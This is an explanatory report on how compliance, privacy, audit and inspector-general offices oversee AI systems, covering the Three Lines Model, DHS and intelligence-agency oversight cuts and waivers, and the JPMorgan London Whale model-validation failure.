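# How funded compliance, audit and privacy offices check AI systems, and whether they build trust

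## What internal oversight offices do and what makes them effective

Internal oversight offices check the work of the rest of an organisation. Compliance officers check whether that work follows the law and the organisation's own rules. Privacy officers look at what happens to personal data, and risk managers assess what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Internal auditors examine all of this, including the work of the other offices, and tell the board whether controls (the rules, checks and approvals that keep risk down) exist and work. Large companies and government agencies had such offices long before they used AI, and many have now asked them to check AI systems too.

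Whether the offices can do that depends partly on money. In 2019 a US inspector general, the head of a federal agency's internal watchdog, predicted that trust in AI would fall if spending on AI outpaced spending on its oversight. The simplest way for that to happen is for an underfunded office to miss a fault that a better-funded one would have caught, and for people then to find out. These two steps need separate evidence.

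### A hiring tool and the three lines

Suppose a company of a few thousand people buys software that reads job applications, scores them and passes the best to a recruiter. The tool saves time, but it could also score women lower because the company's past hires were mostly men, keep applicants' data longer than the law allows, or start scoring differently after a vendor update.

The first line is the people who use the tool and have to deal with those risks first: the head of recruitment who chose it, the recruiters, and the IT staff who connected it to the company's records. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, counts support functions such as human resources as first line, though some practitioners would class human resources as an oversight office. First-line staff decide whether to use the tool, where to set the cut-off score, and whether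 a person looks at the rejections. They remain responsible for the risk, whatever advice others give them.

Second-line staff set rules for the first line and challenge its choices. *Governance and accountability in AI*, a checklist from the UK privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, covers much of what a privacy officer would do here. Before putting any applicant's data into the tool, the company should complete a data protection impact assessment, a written study of what the system does with personal data and what harm could follow. Senior managers should approve the assessment, and staff should review it when the processing changes. The privacy officer would also ask whether the software rejects people with no human involved, because UK law requires safeguards for fully automated decisions with legal or similar effects. A compliance officer might compare the pass rates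 of men and women, and a risk manager would add the tool to the company's list of tracked risks.

Internal auditors are the third line, and they might do their review a year later. They could sample rejected applications to see whether recruiters actually read the ones company policy said they should. They could also check whether the impact assessment came before the launch, and whether the compliance officer's comparison used real applicants or the vendor's demonstration data. Their report goes to management and the board.

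Randstad, a global recruitment company, has some of these parts. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, a survey with case studies, traces the arrangement to 2018, when Randstad's legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of more advanced analytics and brought in the IT department. The two departments wrote AI principles in 2019. Randstad still has no separate AI governance office. A working group handles daily business, a steering committee makes the main decisions, and a data ethics board can take up questions on its own initiative. The company has good reason to be careful, since the EU's AI Act treats recruitment tools as high risk. But the case study relies on information from Randstad itself and mentions no tool that the process rejected.

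### The model behind the example

The division into lines comes from the Three Lines Model, formerly called the "three lines of defense". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and finds one of the first explicit mentions in a 2003 report by the UK's financial regulator. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The IIA published its own version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. A new text replaced that version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026) but kept the core structure (Mims, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, 2026). In the Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a worldwide survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in autumn 2025, 72% of respondents said their organisation used the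 model.

The lines are roles, and one team can hold two of them. The IIA's 2020 text places both the first and second lines within management, so second-line staff are never fully independent of management, even if their chief reports directly to the board. Independence here means freedom from direction by the people being checked. Only internal audit can claim it, and only if auditors make no management decisions and give no assurance about activities they run or recently ran.

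In practice, internal audit is not always separate from the functions it checks. In the Internal Audit Foundation survey, 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit also oversaw or held some second-line duty, most often risk management or internal control. If the hiring company's audit chief also ran compliance, the auditors could not independently judge the compliance officer's comparison of pass rates, so somebody else would have to.

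There is little evidence that these arrangements work. Schuett looked for good studies of whether this oversight model reduces risk and found none. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey covering 37 German multinationals, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured managers' perceptions rather than actual changes in risk.

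Critics of the Three Lines Model in banking, whom Schuett summarises, argue that second-line staff sit too close to the people chasing profit and often lack the skill to challenge them. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. And several layers of checking can produce a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett thinks these objections don't refute the model and that its success depends mostly on how a company implements it. That seems right, but it also means that outsiders learn very little from hearing that a company follows the model.

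### Advising, blocking and reporting afterwards

An office's power to act on a bad system matters more than which line it belongs to. A privacy officer with an advisory role can recommend that a person review every rejection a hiring tool makes, but the head of recruitment can ignore the advice. If the company's rules require her signature before any tool goes live, she can block the launch. An auditor who examines the tool a year later is too late to advise on the launch or block it, but he can tell the board that recruitment ignored the privacy officer's advice.

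Under the 2020 Three Lines Model, second-line staff provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The model doesn't give them a veto, so an organisation that wants one has to add it. The ICO checklist comes close by requiring an assessment before the processing starts, but senior managers give the sign-off and the privacy officer informs their decision.

Internal auditors lack a veto for a different reason. Stopping a launch is a management decision, and an auditor who had approved a tool could not later audit it independently. Staying out of these decisions protects auditors' independence, but it also means they often arrive after the harm. Advice comes early enough to prevent harm, but managers can ignore it. A veto solves that problem, though whoever uses it delays the product and can expect pressure to approve it.

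### Which offices check AI now

The IAPP asked more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories which function in their organisation was primarily responsible for AI governance, and which functions had taken on or would take on additional duties.

| Function | Primary responsibility | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% |
| IT | 17% | 52% |
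| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |
| Audit and internal control | not among the top six | 25% |

Very few organisations had a stand-alone department for AI governance, and 39% had a committee that dealt with AI. Internal audit rightly ranks low among the departments that lead this work, since auditors who ran the AI programme could not audit it. IT's position is more awkward, because IT staff belong to the first line in the hiring example, yet IT leads on AI governance in about one organisation in six.

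IAPP collected these figures in spring 2024, and almost two-thirds of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America. IAPP is the privacy profession's association, so privacy staff are probably over-represented. It produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and both gain if employers decide they need more AI governance. IAPP's *Navigate* (2026) uses a later IAPP survey of nearly 600 people, but it ranks risks and does not update the figures on the division of labour.

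### Five questions for any oversight office

Five facts give a better idea of whether an office can do its job than its presence on an organisation chart does. They apply to a bank or a hospital as much as to the hiring company.

1. Who pays for the office, and how much? Whoever controls the budget can shrink it after an unwelcome finding, and an office with too few people cannot test much however free it is. In the IAPP survey 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% sufficient. Where privacy or legal staff led the work, about two-thirds of the budgets were below $100,000, which is roughly one employee.

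2. To whom does it report? The person who receives bad news decides how far it travels. IIA wants the head of internal audit to answer primarily to the board. AI governance leads most often report to the general counsel (23%), the chief executive (17%) or the chief information officer (14%). Where IT runs AI governance the chief information officer's share rises to 43%, so one executive may answer both for the systems and for the checks on them.

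3. What may it see? An office that has to ask the first line for evidence gets the evidence the first line likes. IIA calls for "unfettered access" to people, resources and data for internal auditors, and sets no such standard for the second line. For the hiring tool, access would mean real scores and real rejections, which the vendor may be reluctant to hand over.

4. What may it stop? Without some power to halt or delay a system, an office depends on persuading the people whose plans it would upset. It also matters who can overrule a refusal, and whether that leaves a record.

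5. Who can remove its head? People who can lose their job for a finding have a reason not to make it. IIA gives the hiring and firing of the chief auditor to the board. The head of a compliance or privacy office often has no such protection, and may serve at the pleasure of an executive whose projects the office reviews.

Fewer heads of internal audit now consider their funding sufficient. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of audit in late 2025 and found that 45% thought their funding mostly or completely sufficient, down from 53% a year earlier. The share who called it insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. The change is more informative than the levels, because few office heads will say they have too much money. Privacy teams seem to be shrinking as well. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals,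 reports a median of five staff, down from eight the year before.

In the audit survey, 59% of audit teams that described themselves as fully or almost fully aligned with the organisation's strategy had sufficient funding, compared with 29% of those only somewhat aligned. Well-aligned auditors may earn their budgets by looking at what matters most, or boards and executives may fund auditors who share their priorities. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a lot when an AI system is central to a company's strategy.

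### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or organisation, and trustworthiness is whether the system or organisation deserves it. The two can easily differ. For example, applicants may accept a biased score or reject a fair one because a computer produced it.

Oversight offices make AI systems more trustworthy when they find a fault and somebody fixes it, but their effect on trust depends on what people hear. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines assurance in terms of trust, as a statement "intended to increase the level of stakeholders' confidence". If an auditor wrongly states that a biased hiring tool is fair, confidence rises and the tool stays biased. An auditor who exposes the bias may lower confidence for a while but leave the company with a better tool.

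The IAPP report measured respondents' confidence that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, but not compliance itself. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The share was 67% where the privacy function led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance did, and 36% where IT did. Among respondents in audit and internal control, 38% were not confident at all, compared with 14% of the whole sample. IAPP took these results as a sign that privacy and ethics offices are better choices to lead AI governance, and that IT and audit are poor ones. But companies that gave the job to ethics and compliance were also much larger than average, which may partly explain their confidence. Auditors may be less confident because their job is to look for failures.

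Trust in a system also differs from trust in the organisation behind it. An applicant might think the scoring software is crude but still trust the company to reconsider a bad rejection. A recruiter who finds the scores excellent might doubt that management would admit it if they turned out to be unfair. Testing the software mostly affects trust in the system, while an office with the authority to force corrections has more effect on trust in the organisation.

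Oversight can also affect each group's trust differently, because each sees different evidence. Staff see the scores every day, while managers and the board read the audit report. Customers, here the applicants, see a rejection email, and the wider public sees nothing until a journalist or a court looks into the system. Regulators can often demand the documents. A critical audit followed by a prompt repair could therefore raise the board's trust in the company without changing the applicants' trust, since they will never learn of the audit.

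## US intelligence agencies and Homeland Security: watchdogs and privacy officers set up by law

Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who predicted a fall in trust, was then the watchdog for the US intelligence community, a group of 17 agencies that includes the CIA. He made the prediction in the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2019), which he signed on 30 April 2019. Congress created his office in 2010 inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and gave it legal powers that few corporate compliance teams can match, including authority to audit and investigate any programme under the director's responsibility. The office also reported to Congress every six months.

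### Atkinson's argument

Atkinson first described a gap between spending on AI and spending on its oversight, which he called "investment asymmetry". The US government planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but he saw little sign that oversight of that AI was a priority. For example, the AIM Initiative, the intelligence agencies' strategy for using machines in their work, had four investment objectives. None explicitly included oversight, though Atkinson allowed that it might be implicit in some of them.

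Overseers would then lack the people, tools and focus to judge whether an AI system was vulnerable to attack, whether its analysis was sound, and whether its use was legal. Atkinson called the result an "accountability deficit". He also thought that Americans would not accept official statements that the agencies were using AI lawfully unless the agencies backed them with evidence that people could understand. If overseers could not supply that evidence, trust in the agencies' AI would fall.

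The early steps are plausible, but the last one needs more support. People could lose trust in the system without learning of any missed fault, if they noticed that nobody independent was vouching for it. Atkinson seems to have had this in mind, but he gave no data on trust. He also gave no figure for oversight spending, which he listed as something for inspectors general to evaluate later.

He also wrote that his own office had received "adequate funding to fulfill its mission". Both statements can be true, since a budget can cover this year's audits and still be too small for the AI systems of the next few years. But his office, the first place one would look for the problem, did not yet have it.

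In April 2020 President Trump dismissed Atkinson, telling Congress he no longer had full confidence in him. Atkinson had earlier alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint about Ukraine that led to Trump's first impeachment. So the president could still dismiss an inspector general who had adequate funding and a legal mandate.

In 2019 Atkinson had called reduced trust in the intelligence agencies' AI a "likely" outcome. In *Deep integrity*, a 2021 article for The Hill, he called it "inevitable" and widened the claim to trust in AI generally. He still had no data on trust to support the stronger claim. He added that most oversight staff lacked "money and will" more than they lacked engineering.

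### Chief AI officers and their budgets

The Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023 requires some inspectors general to audit how their agencies bring AI into intelligence work. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) is one such audit.

In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, which required federal agencies to have a different kind of overseer, a chief AI officer. According to *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, the officer's job was to look for uses of AI and remove barriers to them, but also to oversee impact assessments, keep the agency's public list of AI systems and make sure that staff followed the rules. The officer could exempt a system from the rules if following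 them would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Many of the first appointees already had another operational job, often as chief information officer, which created the same conflict as in companies where IT runs AI governance.

In the fiscal 2025 budget, the president asked Congress for $70 million to support chief AI officers across the government and another $300 million, spread over five years, to deal with major AI risks. Homeland Security requested $9.9 million for its chief AI officer's office, $18 million for its Privacy Office, $48 million for its civil rights office and $233 million for its inspector general. Together, the four offices accounted for only about 0.3% of the department's $107 billion request.

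These sums suggest an imbalance in investment but don't measure it. They are amounts requested, not spent, and all but the first would cover much more than AI. Measuring the imbalance would also require the department's total spending on AI.

The Trump administration kept the chief AI officers when OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two memos. Agencies must still test a "high-impact" system before using it, assess its effects, and have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment. A system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people. But the new memo drops the duty to notify the public in plain language and the right to opt out, and it exempts small pilot projects from the full requirements.

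Langevin also thinks the new grounds for a waiver are broader, because they include an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. The 2024 memo already contained that phrase, so this change looks smaller than she suggests. Both memos require the agency to report its waivers to OMB.

### New rules for national security AI

Neither memo covers AI in national security systems, the AI that Atkinson was worried about. President Biden dealt with it in an October 2024 memorandum, later called NSM-25. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), attached to the memorandum, prohibited some uses, named others as high-impact and set minimum safeguards for them. It also made public trust an explicit aim, stating that AI should not undermine "the public's faith in U.S. national security institutions".

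President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration argued mainly that earlier rules had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. In a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it also objected to what it called "ideological mandates" in the old memorandum.

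NSPM-11 explains trust differently from Atkinson. The White House describes the military as among the most trusted institutions in American life and attributes that trust to an unbroken chain of command. Commanders, directors and agency heads, who would be first-line managers in a company, are therefore responsible for keeping AI within the law. Atkinson wanted somebody outside the programme to check what such people say about their own systems. The memorandum does not mention inspectors general or privacy officers, although they keep whatever powers Congress has given them.

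Supporters can point to the text's requirements that agencies test AI systems for reliability and make sure that people can control them. It also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to produce standard testing methods. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical staff.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that NSPM-11 has nothing like the old framework of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a governance policy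 for national security AI, which was to resemble M-25-21 where appropriate. If that policy has firm safeguards, the June memorandum will have removed less protection than EPIC feared.

### Homeland Security before the 2025 cuts

The Department of Homeland Security runs border control, airport screening and immigration enforcement, so it uses AI on many people who can't realistically refuse. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* counted 158 active uses in the department's list of AI systems, up from 67 in the 2023 list. Some of the increase may come from fuller reporting.

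Two second-line offices were primarily responsible for protecting people's rights when the department used these systems. The Privacy Office and its counterparts in the department's agencies check what a new system does with personal data. They start with a short form called a privacy threshold analysis, which helps show whether a full privacy impact assessment is needed. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints and advised on policy, including on bias in surveillance technology.

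The civil rights office was small and had no power to enforce its advice. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026) reports that it had 144 staff and a $46 million budget in fiscal 2023, in a department of about 240,000 people. The office told advocates that it did not investigate 70% of the complaints it received and only recorded them for analysis. Still, it helped reveal that officials were not properly tracking separated migrant families, and it improved policies against sexual abuse in detention. These are substantial achievements for an advisory office, but neither involved AI.

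A January 2025 audit of AI oversight by the department's inspector general, before the cuts, found that the department could not adequately monitor whether its AI met privacy and civil rights requirements, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The auditors attributed this to "resource challenges". The Privacy Office had no formal way to prioritise compliance reviews or track whether staff finished them. An internal check in 2024 had found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but never finalised it.

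The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had also found that the civil rights office examined some surveillance technologies more closely than others because it had no set procedure for assessing bias, according to Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance*.

The January audit is the best evidence for the middle step of Atkinson's argument, that AI use was growing and the offices responsible for checking it lacked the resources to keep up. But the auditors described missing procedures and unfinished reviews, which don't show that a larger office would have stopped a harmful system. The inspector general also praised the department's new AI policies and working groups while listing 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

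### The cuts and the department's reasons

On 21 March 2025 the department told nearly all staff of the civil rights office and two ombudsman offices that it was abolishing their jobs. One ombudsman handled conditions in immigration detention and the other handled problems with visa and citizenship applications. Isacson and colleagues took the later staffing figures from the December 2025 testimony of Ronald Sartini, an official who helped run all three offices.

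| Office | Staff before 21 March 2025 | Staff in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights and Civil Liberties | 147 | 2 employees and about 25 to 30 contractors, plus its leaders |
| Immigration Detention Ombudsman | 118 | 5 |
| Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman | 40 | 2 |

The Privacy Office was not one of the three, and comparable staffing figures for it seem to be lacking.

Defending the cuts, the department's spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said that the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Saving money was not the department's main argument. Margo Schlanger, who once led the civil rights office, replied that Congress had created it precisely to slow down operations that threaten civil rights.

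Two Democratic senators had warned before the cuts that the civil rights office was "statutorily-required", Bustillo (2025) reported for NPR. In court, the department denied that it was abolishing the offices. Its officials promised to keep them open with far fewer staff, and Sartini testified that the detention ombudsman could still carry out inspections with the smaller staff. Former employees disputed this. The case was still going on a year after the cuts.

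The offices' work shrank along with their staff. As of February 2026, the civil rights office had issued no recommendation memos since the cuts. The detention ombudsman received 280 complaints in the nine months after the cuts, compared with 12,664 in fiscal 2023. Reduced access is a simpler explanation for that fall than a loss of trust, because the ombudsman no longer had case workers in detention centres and detainees could complain only through an online form in English.

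The legal mandate did much more to keep these offices in existence than to protect their capacity. Congress had required a civil rights officer but had not specified the officer's staff or budget, so the department could argue that a handful of people was enough.

### Face recognition and the privacy officers

The face recognition app Mobile Fortify shows what happened to privacy review over the same period. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection have both used it since May 2025 to identify people from photographs. The start date comes from the department's January 2026 AI inventory, as reported by FedScoop, a news site about government technology.

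In November, a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) pointed out that ICE had not completed a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify. The threshold analysis had indicated that one was required. So privacy staff had looked at the app, but the agencies used it without the fuller study that the process normally requires.

The public learned some of this because Customs and Border Protection released the threshold analysis under the Freedom of Information Act. Harper, who covers government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, writes that the department then fired the official who had authorised the release. In December 2025 the Privacy Office ordered staff to label all future threshold analyses as drafts, which would keep them from the public. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts*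 (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, the department also removed several career privacy and records officials who had questioned whether this was legal.

The officials had done the analysis and raised the objection, and they reportedly lost their posts for it. They lacked protection from dismissal, and more money would not have solved that problem. The quality of the privacy analyses can also fall without reducing public trust if nobody outside sees them.

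The rules for face recognition may also have loosened. The department issued a directive on the technology in 2023, when it named its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, as its first chief AI officer. The complaint in a July 2026 lawsuit, published by EPIC (2026), alleges that the government rescinded that directive and a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps.

### Which tools count as high-impact

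Much of the department's AI oversight now depends on whether officials classify a tool as high-impact. M-25-21 requires testing, monitoring and a way to appeal only for those tools. OMB presumes that many law enforcement and biometric tools are high-impact, but agencies can decide otherwise, and FedScoop found that the department did so often in its January 2026 inventory.

One of the department's arguments is that a person reviews the AI's output before acting on it. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a fallacy. Her objection is serious because an output can shape a decision even when a person formally makes it. An agent who sees a name on a screen may look for reasons to believe it. Whether human review is real protection depends on how often agents reject the result, which cannot be determined from the classification alone.

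The department updated the inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's 3 April deadline for having safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a mixed result. The department had filled in most of the missing information on its more than 50 high-impact tools. It also reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact and retired an ICE tool that scored how likely noncitizens were to abscond.

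Other changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, which exempts it from the full safeguards, although it had been operating since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department fell short of even the administration's own minimal standards.

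### The waiver in the 2026 directive

A revised version of the Department of Homeland Security's internal AI directive took effect in September 2026. The earlier version, from January 2025, set out prohibited uses and put the chief AI officer in charge of governance. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the revision keeps most of the earlier version, including the ban on improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals.

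But the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions, as long as the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects that the officer needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, does not have to tell Congress or the public, and can leave the waiver in place indefinitely. M-25-21 allows narrower waivers, which cover its minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. Langevin notes that the department's plan calls for reporting these waivers to OMB and reviewing them every year.

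The same revision narrowed the chief privacy officer's duty from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them. Under the old wording, the officer could object to a lawful system that weakened people's privacy in practice. Now the officer would probably need to identify a rule that the system breaks, and the chief AI officer can waive the rules in the directive.

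An ICE spokesperson answered critics by saying that the agency's AI remains subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements. The spokesperson, who had been asked about a $125 million contract for services that would let ICE monitor a million people, said the chief information officer's staff would check any AI in the contract against the directive. That check offers some protection, but the people doing it are IT staff at the agency that wants the service. The contract is also worth about seven times what the department requested for its whole Privacy Office in fiscal 2025, although it may cover several years and a lot of work that involves no AI.

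Wilkinson reports no case in which the chief AI officer has used the new waiver power. Even unused, the power can weaken the other offices, because a privacy officer who objects to a prohibited use now knows that the chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can permit it anyway.

### Smaller inspector general offices

Inspectors general could in principle catch what these offices miss, as Homeland Security's did in January 2025, but they too have lost a substantial share of their staff. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found in *Oversight diminished* (2026) that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department was 19% smaller in May 2026 than in December 2024. Other estimates, which cover different offices and periods, are lower. A Washington Post investigation put the loss across federal inspectors general at about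 16.6% since January 2025, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump*. Government Executive (2026) cites the nonprofit Public Citizen's figure of about 12%.

The president also fired 11 of the 13 Cabinet department inspectors general. A federal court later ruled the mass firing unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

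Funding does not explain the loss of staff very well. Piper found in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget asked for cuts averaging 12% relative to 2024, but that Congress had not let average funding fall since fiscal 2024. The administration can still shrink an office by leaving vacancies open or encouraging people to leave. Anyone who followed Atkinson's argument and looked only at appropriations would have missed most of the change.

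In the first half of fiscal 2026, Cabinet department inspectors general also issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. The offices at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments lost the largest shares of their staff and had the steepest falls in investigative reports. The Partnership points out that most investigations are optional, so a shrinking office drops them first. Homeland Security's inspector general took nine months to publish one semiannual report, about five months longer than the law allows, and partly blamed government shutdowns.

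The effect on reviews of AI is unknown, because the Partnership didn't sort the reports it counted by subject. Audits that Congress has ordered, like the one at the Energy Department, are probably less likely to be dropped than those an inspector general chooses to do, because an optional review of a face recognition app needs the same few auditors as a review of detention contracts or disaster relief.

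### Has trust changed?

No survey appears to have measured trust in how Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies use AI both before and after these changes. The closest figure Langevin cites is from an October 2025 Pew Research Center study, in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. This is a single measurement of trust in the government's regulation of AI, not in its own use of AI.

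Isacson and colleagues wrote their report for two organisations, one of which runs a migrant shelter on the Mexican border and had filed complaints with the civil rights office for years. In 2023, when that office still had its full staff, the same organisations described civil society as "disenchanted" because most complaints led to no accountability. The organisations are advocates and were not writing about AI, but their experience suggests that restoring the office's budget would not win complainants' trust unless the department also had to act on the office's findings.

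## Banks: model validation teams that can refuse a model

Some internal reviewers at banks can keep a system out of use, a power that the civil rights office at Homeland Security lacked. Banks depend on models, which are calculations that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a portfolio could lose in a day. A bad estimate can cost a bank billions, so regulators expect people who did not build a model to test it, normally before the bank relies on it. Bankers call this model validation. Validators usually sit in the second line, and internal audit checks whether they do the job properly.

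Model validation teams at US banks long followed a single document, the guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

### How validators test a model

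Under SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to keep an inventory of its models that recorded what each one was for, who built it, who validated it and when, and any limits on its use. The inventory had to come first because validators can't test a model they don't know about.

Validation itself has three parts. Suppose a bank wants to use a machine-learning model to score applications for credit cards.

Validators first check a model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense for its purpose. They read the developers' documentation and question the choice of data and assumptions. They might notice that the developers trained the model only on people the bank had accepted, so there was little data for scoring the kind of people it used to reject.

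Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Customers and the economy change, and a source of the model's data may start recording monthly instead of annual income. Validators or the model's users watch for such changes and check that staff still run the model as its developers intended.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what actually happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 customers a 3% chance of default, about 30 of them should default. If 60 do, the model is badly wrong, even if it is well designed. This evidence is the hardest to dispute, but for new loans it can take a year or more to arrive. Validators can get some of it sooner by back-testing, which means running the model on past data and comparing its estimates with known results.

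### Effective challenge

The agencies built SR 11-7 around the principle of "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have better incentives when they work separately from developers and their pay doesn't depend on the model's launch. Competence means having enough technical skill to find faults that the developers missed or chose not to mention, and influence means being able to get the bank to act on those faults. The 2011 guidance said control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models. Control staff could let a bank use a model temporarily before validation was complete, but with deadlines and limits on its use.

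So a validator at a bank that followed the guidance had more authority than the privacy officer in the hiring example, who could only advise. SR 11-7 was guidance, not a regulation, but bank examiners used it to judge a bank's controls. Banks and their service providers relied on it heavily, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

### The London Whale

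In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan's separate model review group approved a faulty model from its Chief Investment Office, which invests deposits that the bank has not lent out. Traders in the office's London branch had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank lost about $6 billion on these positions, and one of the traders became known in the market as the London Whale.

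One of the main limits on the traders used value at risk, or VaR. A daily VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the bank expects to lose less than $100 million on 95 trading days out of 100. It doesn't measure how much the bank could lose on the other five days.

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened next. In January 2012 the investment office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit while the investment office was finishing a new VaR model. When the bank switched to the new model at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not sold anything to bring it down, and they kept buying. Over the first quarter the face value of the portfolio roughly tripled, from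 $51 billion to $157 billion.

The investment office had good reasons to want a new model, since it thought the old one overstated the office's risk, and new international rules on bank capital required banks to update their VaR calculations anyway. But a unit over its limit also has a reason to prefer whichever model gives the lower number. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), slides from the bank's internal investigation, dates the discovery of errors in the new model to early May. The bank then went back to the old model.

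### Dividing by the sum

The best-known error was in a spreadsheet formula. To estimate how much a portfolio might lose, the model needed a measure of how much certain default rates usually moved from day to day. The spreadsheet should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum.

Suppose a rate rises from 1.9% to 2.1% on Monday and falls back to 1.9% on Tuesday.

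| | Change in the rate | Divided by the average (2.0) | Divided by the sum (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.2 | +10% | +5% |
| Tuesday | −0.2 | −10% | −5% |

The typical daily move is 10%, but the spreadsheet shows 5%. Every change comes out at half its true size, whatever the numbers, because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average. Volatility, which measures the typical size of the changes, is therefore halved too. If a position loses $1 million for each 1% move, a typical bad day costs $10 million, but the spreadsheet shows $5 million.

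This one formula may not fully explain why the office's VaR halved. In its final report of January 2013, the bank's task force found that the error had probably halved measured volatility and lowered VaR, but it could not tell how much lower VaR was as a result. The spreadsheet may not have contained the error for every instrument, other parts of the calculation may have offset it, and the investment office expected the new method to give lower figures even without mistakes. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats the error as an example of a very common problem, since anyone who passes a spreadsheet on can add a mistake to it.

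### Why the reviewers approved the model

In its account of the review, the company's own task force reported that the man who developed the model worked for the investment office and had never built a VaR model before. He asked for more support and did not get it. Running the model meant copying and pasting data by hand between spreadsheets.

The reviewers recorded that the manual process was prone to error, but approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate it. They had no good reason to think the office could do so in time, and nobody checked later whether it had. They also accepted limited back-testing, partly because the office lacked the data for more. The office's risk managers, who might have objected, saw themselves more as users of the model than as people responsible for it.

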